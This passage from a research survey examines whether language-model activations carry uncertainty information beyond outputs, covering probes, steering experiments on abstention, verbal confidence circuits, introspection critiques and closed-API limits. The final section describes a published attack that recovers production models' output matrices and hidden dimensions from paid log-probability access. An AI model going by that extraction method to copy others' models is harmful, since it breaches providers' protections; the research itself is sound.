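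Armstrong and colleagues' direction also beat cloze scoring on TruthfulQA, where there is good reason to expect activations to have an advantage. Models learn to predict human text, so they can give a popular falsehood a higher output score than the truth even if they also represent the statement as false. But a trained direction could also succeed on TruthfulQA by learning how correct answers are worded, since many of them deny the question's premise or decline to comment. A classifier trained on the text of the answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

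Activations also fail to distinguish some confident errors from correct answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) finds that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge and carry little information about whether the result is true. When a false answer drew on associations the model had learned, its activations largely overlapped with those of correct answers, and standard detectors failed. False answers without such associations formed a separate, easily detected cluster. A probe may therefore work best on errors where the model has little to recall, which are also the errors where its answers are most likely to vary.

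### What remains after removing confidence

A probe and a confidence score can have similar AUROCs and still catch different errors. To find out whether they do, a researcher can measure how well the probe predicts errors among cases where the model is equally confident. The standard tool is partial correlation. For a probe score x, an error measure y and a lack of confidence z, it is

r(x, y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

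where r_xy is the ordinary correlation between x and y, and so on. Suppose the probe's score has a correlation of 0.5 with errors and 0.6 with lack of confidence, and lack of confidence has a correlation of 0.6 with errors. The partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.64, or 0.22. More than half of the original correlation came from something that the probe shared with confidence.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, applied this to language models reading Wikipedia articles. The error measure was the loss on each token, the negative log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Carmichael converted all the values to ranks and controlled for the probability of the model's top token and the norm of the activation (its length as a vector). With these controls, the correlation for the smallest GPT-2 fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Across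 14 models, the average fall was 60.3 per cent, and the range was 43.8 to 75.8 per cent.

This percentage measures the fall in a correlation coefficient, not the share of the information that the outputs hold. It also depends on which outputs Carmichael controlled for. Adding the output distribution's entropy as a third control lowered GPT-2's coefficient again, to 0.211, so the probe had also been tracking the shape of the distribution.

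For a stricter control, Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict the loss from the whole final-layer activation, then removed everything its predictions explained. This comes close to testing whether a middle layer holds anything that is missing from the full set of logits. The table shows the correlation that remained after each control.

| Model | Confidence and norm removed | Final-layer prediction also removed |
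|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.288 | 0.140 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.137 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |

About half of the remainder survived in the first three models, but almost none did in the two Llama models. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same number of layers and the same activation size, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them. A better reader of the final layer might have removed more in the first three models, although making the network up to eight times wider made no difference for Qwen 2.5 7B.

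The Pythia models come in several sizes, all trained on the same data. Early in training, the activations of the 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameter versions both clearly held information that their outputs lacked. By the end, this was still true of the smaller model but not of the larger one, even though the larger one had become better at predicting text. A result about what one model's activations hold beyond its outputs therefore can't be assumed to apply to another model, even a closely related one.

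The remainder does not reliably shrink with model size either. In Qwen 2.5, after Carmichael controlled for confidence and norm, it stayed between 0.21 and 0.28 from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues found that the probe's lead nearly disappeared between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, but the larger models had almost mastered the task. When the margin already has an AUROC of 0.98, a probe can lead by at most 0.02. Separating the effect of size from the effect of an easy task would require problems that stay hard for the larger models.

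The remainder had limited practical value. Carmichael flagged the 10 per cent of tokens that each method rated most doubtful, counting any loss above the median as an error. On GPT-2, 10.8 per cent of all errors were caught by the probe but missed by confidence, compared with 8.1 per cent if tokens had been flagged at random. High loss on a token also doesn't mean that an answer is wrong, since the next word of an article can simply be unpredictable. When Carmichael applied the same kind of probe to fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57. Activations had an advantage on that set in other tests because those probes were trained on labels for correctness.

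### Taking out the difficulty of the question

Besides confidence, a probe can pick up properties of the question. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, recording activations after a model had read a question but before it had written anything. A linear probe on these activations could predict whether the coming answer would be right. At that point, the probe can only be picking up something about the question, probably its difficulty.

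A baseline that uses the difficulty of the questions can match most of a probe's success at predicting correctness. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the rates of correct answers in three categories of question were 62.2, 33.3 and 19.5 per cent. A probe on the hidden state predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best baseline, which could use the category, but 2.5 points worse within the obscure questions. Both differences were smaller than the variation between test folds. The paper points out that a model must represent its own decisions, such as whether to refuse, but need not represent whether its answer is correct.

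*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* measured the effect of adding difficulty to the baseline. The model, which runs the same layers four times on each token, worked on logic puzzles. The probe used only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, from attempts that had not yet stated an answer. On the first set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token log-probabilities. This looks like strong evidence that the activations hold something the outputs lack.

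The next 1,164 questions tested difficulty directly. Token log-probabilities alone scored 0.530, and adding the hidden states raised the score to 0.683. Adding six facts about the puzzle instead, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof, raised it to 0.681. All three together scored 0.734. The hidden states therefore added 0.053 to the score from log-probabilities and puzzle facts, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the gain may have been zero.

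Comparing two attempts at the same puzzle holds difficulty constant. The probe gave the correct attempt the higher score in 74 per cent of 73 pairs, and the baseline did so in 52 per cent. But a simple classifier counting the words in the same 48 tokens reached 75 per cent, so the probe's result doesn't show that activations hold anything the text lacks. In most pairs the wrong attempt went on to state its answer sooner, and the probe did well only on those pairs. It had apparently detected early signs of a rushed answer, which were also in the text.

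Features of the text can also do nearly as well as a probe on finished work. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, a probe on complete solutions to hard mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model went back over its work, had 0.78 for a 4B model and 0.77 for an 8B one. The probe's lead was statistically clear but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, ten features of the visible answer scored 0.947 for the 4B model, compared with 0.818 for the probe, because the model's failures were mostly fragments and half-finished sentences that were easy to recognise.

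*Masked by Consensus* (2026) controls for difficulty in another way. It compares two probes that predict a model's errors, one using that model's activations and the other using a different model's activations for the same questions. If both predict the errors equally well, they are using something the two models share. On random samples of questions, the model's own activations had no advantage, much as in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. But the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, which can hide a signal specific to one of them. On factual questions where their results differed, a model's own activations predicted its success about 5 per cent better than the other model's did. This is some of the best evidence that activations hold something specific to one model, but it doesn't show that the outputs lack that information, because the model's own logits might have contained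 it too.

### Logits and activations from the same trials

A researcher can test whether a model encodes something its outputs lack only by measuring both the activations and the outputs on the same trials. Published figures from separate experiments can't be subtracted. In the earlier example, a probe that detected only difficulty had an AUROC of 0.80 on a mixture of easy and hard questions, but it would score 0.5 on the hard questions alone. If another team tested the logit margin on just the hard questions and reported 0.65, subtracting the published figures would make the probe look better than the margin by 0.15, when on the hard questions it would be worse by 0.15.

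Testing both methods on the same trials also makes small differences measurable. Villuri and colleagues repeatedly redrew their set of logical structures at random and recomputed both AUROCs on each draw. Luck in the draw affects both scores, so much of it cancels in the difference. For the 4B model, the probe's lead of 0.010 had a 95 per cent interval from 0.001 to 0.019. With fewer problems, even a larger lead can be statistically inconclusive. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, predicted whether an irrelevant detail in a physics problem, such as the floor area of the laboratory, would lower the probability that a model gave to the right answer. On 135 groups of problems, a probe scored 0.760 and a classifier based on token entropy scored 0.727, but the paired test found no significant difference. Both were fitted to the same labels, so the comparison is fairer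 than one between a trained probe and a raw score.

To test directly whether activations add information, a researcher can train one classifier on the output scores and the question's difficulty, train a second on those plus the activations, and compare the two on questions neither has seen. The result depends on how the second classifier combines its inputs. In earlier versions of the looped-model study, the author compressed 24,576 activation values and a handful of output features together before training. The output features kept about 0.01 per cent of the weight, so the "combined" classifier was effectively a probe on the activations alone, and its lead over the baseline did not measure the gain from adding activations. The corrected version compressed only the activations and added the other features afterwards.

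The claim should also name the output that the probe beat. A probe's lead over written answers may disappear with a new threshold, and its lead over the logit margin may disappear once a classifier can use the full logits. Of these experiments, Carmichael's final-layer control comes closest to testing a probe against everything in the logits. A modest correlation with token loss remained after that control, though not in every model. Such a test requires activations, so log-probabilities alone aren't enough. Anyone who has the activations and the output matrix can calculate the logits for the same trial, so a probing study that leaves out this baseline has usually omitted a measurement that would have taken almost no extra work.

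## Whether models use and report their own uncertainty

A model may act on a signal that a probe can read without reflecting that signal in its stated confidence. For example, it might decline most of the questions it would get wrong, yet still answer "95 per cent" whenever it is asked how sure it is. Another model might state well-calibrated confidence but never decline a question. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether a model uses its uncertainty and whether it reports it, although both tests involve changing the internal state and measuring the effect.

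### Adding a vector to the activations

An internal state and a model's behaviour can be correlated because they share a cause. For example, an obscure name might both lower confidence and trigger a habit of refusing. Rewording the question doesn't show whether the state affects the behaviour, because the new wording also changes other activations. To test the effect of one state, an experimenter has to keep the text fixed and change the activation directly, which requires the highest level of access.

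Steering does this by adding a vector to an activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and token position, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. Researchers usually build v from two groups of trials:

v = (average h on high-confidence trials) − (average h on low-confidence trials)

Suppose activations had only two entries, and the high-confidence average was (3, 1) and the low-confidence average was (1, 2). Then v, the difference between them, is (2, −1), and adding v with an α of 0.5 turns an activation of (2, 2) into (3, 1.5). The later layers then run as usual on the altered activation. A negative α pushes the activation towards low confidence.

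If applying v changes the model's behaviour, something in v other than confidence may be the cause, because v contains every average difference between the two groups. A large enough vector in any direction can also disrupt a model. Researchers therefore test random vectors of the same length, or apply v at token positions where it should have no effect.

### An abstention experiment in four phases

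*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, from a team mostly at Google DeepMind, tests whether models use their own uncertainty. The researchers gave each of 1,000 hard factual questions four options. For a question about who received an engineering award, the wrong options included Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

| Phase | What the models did | Models | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
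| 1 | Answered, with no way to abstain | All four | Log-probabilities of the answer tokens |
| 2 | Answered the same questions, with abstention as a fifth option | All four | Text, plus confidence from phase 1 |
| 3 | Repeated phase 2 under steering, on 500 questions | Gemma 3 27B | Reading and changing activations |
| 4 | Abstained below a confidence set by the prompt | All four | Text, plus confidence from phase 1 |

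The other three models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The researchers dropped a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4 per cent of the questions.

In phase 1, confidence was the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. It ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the model. The models could not yet abstain in this phase, so the choice to abstain could not influence the confidence measure.

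The phase 2 prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1 per cent, up from 63.7 per cent in phase 1. The researchers then predicted abstention from phase 1 confidence. For Gemma the fitted formula was

P(abstain) = σ(2.69 − 5.57c − 0.84d)

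where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), c is Gemma's confidence and d is how easy the question was, measured by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs. On a question of average difficulty, Gemma would abstain 61 per cent of the time at a confidence of 0.3 and 23 per cent at 0.6.

For GPT-4o, confidence had roughly ten times the effect on abstention of the question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. Still, confidence alone scored only 0.11 on a scale where 0 means predicting abstention no better than always guessing the overall rate and 1 means perfect prediction.

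In phase 4, the prompt told the models to rate their confidence silently and abstain if it fell below a threshold T, which ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which abstaining and answering were equally likely was about

T = 1.80c − 97.6

with c now in per cent. At 80 per cent confidence this gives 46, so GPT-4o abstained about half the time even when the instructions clearly told it to answer. A model that followed them exactly would switch at 80. DeepSeek came close, at 76, while Gemma switched at 54.

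Gemma had barely responded to the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one under which it always abstained at a threshold of 100 per cent. The size of its response partly reflects that selection. Phase 4 also manipulated only the instruction, so it shows that the threshold in the prompt affects abstention, but its evidence about confidence is correlational, as in phase 2.

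### Steering Gemma towards and away from abstaining

In phase 3, the researchers changed Gemma's internal state directly, using a steering vector. To build it, they took phase 2 trials in which Gemma had chosen a correct answer and ranked them by the probability of the most likely answer minus the probability of abstaining. They selected 25 trials from the top and 25 from the bottom, balanced so that neither group favoured one option number. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations at the end of the prompt. They scaled it to 3 per cent of the typical length of an activation and multiplied it by factors from -2 to 2.

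Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28 per cent of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent. These figures are averages over steering at layers 30 to 40 of the model's 62.

Accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2 per cent under the most cautious steering to 53.7 per cent under the most confident. This implies that Gemma was right on about 51 per cent of the extra questions it answered under high-confidence steering. Steering changed how readily Gemma answered, but Gemma's caution only weakly predicted which answers were wrong.

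### How much of the effect passes through confidence

Steering could reduce abstention by making the model more confident, or by making it answer more readily at the same confidence. Mediation analysis tries to separate such routes by measuring intermediate quantities, called mediators. The researchers used two:

- Confidence shift: the change in the top answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining.
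- Policy shift: the change in how likely the model is to abstain at a given confidence.

For each mediator, one regression estimates a, how much the mediator changes per unit of steering. Another estimates b, how much abstention changes with the mediator when steering and the other mediator stay fixed. The effect along that route is a × b. For the confidence shift, a was 0.107 and b was −5.15, which gives an effect of −0.55. That is 67 per cent of the total effect of steering, which was −0.82 in log-odds of abstaining. The policy route accounted for another 26 per cent.

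A direct effect of −0.32 remained, which is 39 per cent of the total. The three percentages add up to about 132 per cent, so they are not shares of a whole. The researchers note that the parts need not sum to the total in a logistic regression, where adding predictors rescales the coefficients.

The confidence shift is also too closely tied to the outcome to be an informative mediator. Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. This depends only on the margin before steering plus the confidence shift. A vector that only raised the logit of the abstention option would also produce a large "confidence" route. The 67 per cent figure therefore adds little to the finding that steering changed abstention.

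### Confidence or the decision to abstain

The choice of trials raises a similar doubt about what the steering vector represents. In the high-confidence group, the top answer had an average probability of 0.64 and abstention 0.12. In the low-confidence group the figures were 0.29 and 0.27, so Gemma was almost as likely to abstain as to give its top answer. The gap between the two probabilities was 0.50 larger in the high-confidence group, and 0.15 of that difference came from the lower probability of abstaining. The vector may therefore represent the decision to abstain, either alongside uncertainty about the answer or instead of it.

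The selection limits this problem somewhat, since all 50 trials ended in a correct answer rather than an abstention. The researchers also report that steering raised the top answer's probability and lowered that of abstention. But the five probabilities add up to 1, so this can happen without any change in the four answers' relative probabilities. For example, if the answers start at 0.37, 0.15, 0.13 and 0.10, and steering cuts abstention from 0.25 to 0.05 while keeping the answers in the same proportions, the top answer rises to 0.47.

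A cleaner test would build the steering vector from phase 1 activations, where the model had no option to abstain, and apply it in phase 2. The researchers chose phase 2 activations because they thought a steering vector should come from the context in which it will be used. Tracking the top answer's share among the four answers alone would also help.

A further analysis in the same paper partly answers the objection. Gemma's activations just before it answered in phase 1 predicted whether it would abstain in phase 2, with an AUROC of 0.77 even after the researchers removed what token-based and stated confidence could explain. Something relevant to abstention was therefore present before Gemma had the option to abstain. It may not be confidence, since neither confidence measure captures it. It was not a hidden estimate of correctness either, because a probe for correctness on the same activations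 added nothing. It could be familiarity with the subject, for example. The steering result establishes that an internal state drives Gemma's abstention, but the evidence that this state is uncertainty is weaker.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of tools in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to study how models report their uncertainty. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, after which the model gave its rating.

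Gemma might compute its confidence at that colon, after the request for a rating, or it might compute it earlier, at the line break straight after the answer, and retrieve it later. Information in a language model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. If changing that activation changes the rating, something that affects the rating must have formed before the request. Kumaran and colleagues changed the activation in four ways.

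| Intervention | Change at the line break | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Add a high- or low-confidence vector | It rose or fell accordingly |
| Patching | Blank out the answer, then restore the line break's original activation | Part of the lost confidence returned |
| Noising | Substitute an average over 100 other trials | It became partly disrupted |
| Swapping | Substitute the activation from a different question | It moved towards the other question's rating |

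Swapping is the most informative of these because it tests whether the activations at the line break represent confidence or only the content of the answer. Swapping activations between two questions with similar ratings had much less effect than swapping them between questions with different ratings, even though both swaps introduce the same amount of content from another question.

The same interventions on the token after the line break had almost no effect. The strongest steering pushed activations slightly outside their natural range, but it did so about equally at both tokens, so general disruption can't explain the difference in effect.

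Steering worked best at layers 21 to 25 for the line break and at layers 30 to 35 for the final colon, which suggests that the information is present at the line break before it reaches the colon. To trace the route, Kumaran and colleagues blocked the flow of information between chosen tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit. Blocking the path from the line break to the colon changed 21 per cent of the ratings. Blocking the colon's direct access to the question and answer changed about 10 per cent, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. This supports the view that the model retrieves the information from the line break, but most ratings stayed the same under either block, so other routes must also carry it.

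The main results also held for a smaller Qwen model and, in part, for Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering. Adding noise at the line break had no effect in Magistral, possibly because its written reasoning carried the same information at many other positions.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models compute confidence automatically as they answer, but their experiment shows only that the confidence formed before the model was asked for a rating. The prompt begins by announcing a question and an answer that the model gave earlier, which already suggests a review. The activation at the line break would be identical to the one during ordinary answering only if all the earlier text were identical, so the experiment doesn't establish that confidence forms whenever the model answers a question.

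They also tested whether the rating merely restates the answer's token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities, including the mean, the minimum and the value for the first token, together explained 10 per cent of the variance in stated confidence. The activation at the line break explained a further 38 per cent. The summaries cover only the tokens Gemma chose, not its full logits. Despite the additional information, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the mean log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

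### Components that inflate confidence

A model's stated confidence can depend on an internal state and still mislead if that state responds to the wrong thing. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that make it state high confidence in wrong answers. They studied two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a question and then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

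To measure how strongly the model favoured high confidence ratings, Zhao and colleagues took the average logit of six high ratings, such as 90, and subtracted the average logit of six low ones, such as 10. They then replaced the model's wrong answer in the prompt with the correct one and recorded how this gap changed. In some cases the gap fell sharply, meaning the model was less confident in the correct answer than in its own wrong one. They used those cases to estimate how much each connection between the network's components contributed to the gap.

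The components that mattered were mostly in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same across different sets of questions. Cutting the top 3,000 of more than half a million connections removed 74 to 79 per cent of the gap. Steering ten components away from high confidence reduced Qwen's calibration error on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11, and Llama's from 0.57 to 0.02.

Lowering every rating would also improve the calibration of an overconfident model. For Llama, a standard method that remaps the stated numbers without changing the network reduced the calibration error to 0.008 on held-out questions. The interventions are better evidence about what produces the ratings than about how to improve them.

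Zhao and colleagues ran a control experiment that showed what those components respond to. Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the researchers tried four kinds of replacement across many such questions.

| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 |
| True answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
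| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The mechanism responded mainly to whether the answer was the one the model had given. A mechanism that detected errors would have responded differently to "politician" and "priest". This result fits the earlier suggestion that stated confidence signals the model's commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct.

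The result covers only part of how models rate themselves, because Zhao and colleagues selected cases in which the true answer lowered confidence. When they repeated the search on cases in which the true answer raised confidence, none of the ten most important components were the same. A model may therefore have one set of components that raises confidence in its own answer and another that responds to the truth, with its stated confidence depending on both.

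### The sceptical case about introspection

Some researchers go further and conclude from results like these that language models can introspect, meaning that they can observe and report their own internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines two kinds of experiment used to support that conclusion.

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) measured a model's activations on a set of sentences and used the results to sort the sentences into two classes. They then showed the model some sentences with their labels and asked it to label new ones. A model could predict one set of labels just by judging the acts the sentences described, even though the task seems to require access to its own activations. Those labels came from a probe trained to detect wrongdoing, and the sentences described acts such as telling a crying baby that one loves or hates her.

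Singh and colleagues tested this in two ways on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They first retrained the probe on randomly shuffled labels, so that it still defined a direction in the activations but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always guessing the more common label. The second test used labels taken from the main directions in which activations vary. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the vectors assigned to each word before any layer has run, and the classifier did about as well as the models.

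In a related experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) had models predict how strongly their activations favoured a fact they had learned over a false claim in the prompt, such as that Rome is the capital of France. Llama 3 70B chose the correct level out of three 46 per cent of the time, and Gemma 3 27B did so 48 per cent of the time. A classifier given only the input vectors for two names, such as France and Rome, scored 50 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for Gemma.

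These controls remove the evidence for introspection but do not show that models lack it. A model might have access to some of its states and still fail to learn an arbitrary direction from a few hundred examples.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran the second kind of experiment, which used steering, for his 2025 paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the prompt told a Claude model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind. On some trials Lindsey added a vector for a concept to the model's activations, and on others he added nothing. The model was asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Claude models detected some of the injections and rarely reported one when there was none.

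A model can detect that something is odd without identifying that it happened inside the network. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could answer only "injected" or "not injected", but they also labelled many of the altered prompts as injections. When given a third option for altered prompts, Llama performed near chance and Gemma mostly reported that nothing had happened. Qwen 2.5 72B detected almost nothing in either version.

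This suggests the models were responding to anything unusual. But the failure is hard to interpret, because a model could identify the trials with added sentences just by reading the prompt. Some of the errors may reflect a poor grasp of the task. The results also varied with the wording, and Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on Lindsey's model, which isn't available outside Anthropic.

Rivera and Africa (2026) trained a Qwen model to detect injected concepts, and it caught 95.5 per cent of them with no false alarms. The training may have taught the model a new skill instead of revealing one it already had. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models could notice that a concept had been injected without identifying it, and often guessed common words such as "apple".

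### Privileged access and what it leaves out

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The first, privileged access, requires a model's report to depend on something about its internal state that an observer couldn't recover from the input alone. They express this with mutual information I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For an input t, activations h(t) and a label y, I(t; y) should be low and I(h(t); y) should be high.

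The formula can't literally be satisfied when the label is computed from ordinary activations, because the input and the fixed weights determine the activations and therefore the label. Both quantities then equal the full information in y. The condition makes sense for an observer who lacks the weights or can't do the computation. Steering experiments satisfy it more directly, because an observer can't tell from the text whether the experimenter has intervened.

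On this account, introspection requires privileged access, but privileged access isn't sufficient, because everything a language model does is a computation on its own activations. For example, a model labelling a film review as positive relies on an internal representation of the review's tone, which wouldn't normally be called introspection. The account therefore also requires a second-order process, a computation that takes as input a representation of another computation in the same system. Behaviour alone can't establish that a model has such a process. Better evidence would be an intervention that damages the model's confidence ratings but leaves its answers intact. Singh and colleagues apply this standard to introspection in the sense of direct inner monitoring. They accept that a model might introspect in a weaker sense, by inferring its own states the way an outside observer would.

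### The confidence findings after the critique

Singh and colleagues didn't test confidence, so their results don't refute either Google DeepMind paper. But their first control does expose a weakness in the correlations from phases 2 and 4 of the abstention experiment. In that experiment, the researchers represented each question's content with ten numbers that captured only 23 per cent of the variation in a small text model's output. A classifier trained on the full questions and options might predict abstention just as well as confidence does. Differences in the text couldn't explain the steering result, though, because the text was the same at every steering strength. They couldn't explain the result of the swapping experiment either, for the same reason.

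The claim that stated confidence is second-order is less well supported. Kumaran and colleagues defend it by noting that interventions just before the answer left the rating unchanged, while interventions just after the answer changed it. But the design guarantees half of the separation that Singh and colleagues ask for, because the answer was already fixed in the prompt and nothing done at the line break could have altered it. Gemma may only have judged whether the answer fitted the question, as it would judge anyone else's answer. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process counts as introspection in a stronger sense. Having the model rate identical answers, presented sometimes as its own and sometimes as another model's, would help answer that question.

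The state Gemma uses may also differ from the state it reports. Steering at the last token before the answer changed how often Gemma abstained, but in the other paper, steering at the corresponding position did not change its stated confidence. The prompts and vectors differed, so the contrast is only suggestive. Steering with a single vector and measuring both abstention and stated confidence on the same questions would test this directly.

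## Whether results from open models hold for closed ones

Nearly every probing and steering experiment described so far used an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are closed, so outsiders send text to a company's servers and get back only what the company chooses to return. Applying the results to those models assumes that they work similarly. Outsiders can test that assumption only through the companies' interfaces, which now allow less testing than they did in 2025.

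### What outsiders can measure at the end of 2026

| Provider and models | Reasoning | Log-probabilities | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Always on | None | No control |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Optional | Only with reasoning off; number unspecified | Adjustable only with reasoning off |
| Google: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Medium by default | None, according to a forum reply | Fixed at 1.0 |
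| Google: Gemini 4 models | At least low | No official statement | No supported control |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Always on | No documented option | Fixed at 1.0 |

The OpenAI rows come from *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers. Developers have to remove the parameters for log-probabilities, temperature and top-p unless a model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, but the other three models do, which implies that those three can return log-probabilities with reasoning off. One user in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got the earlier GPT-5.4 to return 20 alternatives per token, although similar requests had failed with server errors. Log-probabilities collected with reasoning off can't settle a claim about the same model with reasoning on.

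Google introduced log-probabilities and withdrew them within about a year. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Google's cloud platform in July 2025, and in December Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still listed an option to return between 1 and 20 top candidates at each step. By July 2026, the page no longer listed that option. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that requests for log-probabilities from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until the service began rejecting them. When J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a reply apparently from Google staff described it as intended for all 3.x models. This forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, and it doesn't cover Gemini 4.

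Developers are also losing control of temperature. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k that a developer sets, and Google warned that later generations would return an error. For Gemini 4, Google Cloud tells developers to remove all three. Neon, whose gateway passes requests to Google's models, lists temperature as supported for Gemini 4 Argon, but a service can accept a parameter without applying it.

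AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only temperature allowed for that model. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1's interface as the same apart from a few changes. LiteLLM, software that connects programs to many models, reports that other temperatures produce an error. Neither OpenAI's guide nor Anthropic's covers the newest versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the settings for those models may differ.

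A setting that a service ignores can do more damage than one it rejects. In the 2024 semantic entropy procedure, researchers sample an extra answer at a temperature of 0.1 and grade it as the model's best attempt. With the logits of 2, 1 and 0 for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, that answer would almost always be Canberra. On Gemini 3.6 Flash, the request would succeed, but the service would sample at 1.0 instead, and the answer would be wrong about a third of the time.

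Google and Anthropic also reject requests that supply the opening words of the model's reply. Experimenters therefore can't use Aichberger and colleagues' search for alternative meanings, which forces a different token and lets the model finish the sentence. They also can't interrupt a model's reasoning and supply the start of an answer to see which option the model favours.

### Semantic entropy under fixed settings

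Discrete semantic entropy needs only text, so it still works on all of these models. But Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists defaults of 1.0 for temperature, 0.95 for top-p and 64 for top-k, and developers can't change them. Suppose the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.80, Sydney 0.16 and Melbourne 0.04. Canberra and Sydney add up to 0.96, which exceeds the top-p limit, so the filter removes Melbourne and rescales the other two to 0.83 and 0.17. The entropy of the sampled answers is then 0.45 nats instead of 0.60, and drawing more samples won't correct the error.

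When a model reasons before answering, an outsider can't calculate the distortion, because the filter can also apply to every token of the reasoning. If the filter removed an average of 1 per cent of the probability at each step, the unfiltered model would write a 500-token chain with none of the removed tokens only about 0.7 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). The filter would therefore rule out nearly all of the unfiltered model's chains. The answers might still be distributed much as they would be without the filter, but an outsider who can't turn it off can't check.

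Claude Fable 5 has a milder restriction. Its top-p must be at least 0.99 or left unset, so the filter can remove at most 1 per cent of the probability at each step.

Researchers can still test claims about what users will see when sampling settings are fixed, because users' answers are sampled with the same settings. Fixed settings matter for claims about the model's own distribution and for comparisons between models. An experimenter comparing Gemini 3.6 Flash with an open model should run the open model at the same temperature, top-p and top-k.

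Cost also limits how many answers can be sampled. Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic. If each answer takes 1,000 tokens including the reasoning, ten answers to each of 1,000 questions cost $500. The 9,900 samples needed to estimate a 1 per cent probability to within about a tenth of its value cost almost as much.

### Why companies restrict log-probabilities

Log-probabilities reveal parts of the model that produced them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing part of a production language model*, used ordinary paid access to recover the output matrices of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 each. The output matrix is the final layer, which turns activations into logits. They recovered the matrices only up to certain transformations, but they also found the models' hidden dimensions, the number of entries in each activation,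 which were 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They found the exact hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo too, and estimated that recovering its whole output matrix would cost under $2,000.

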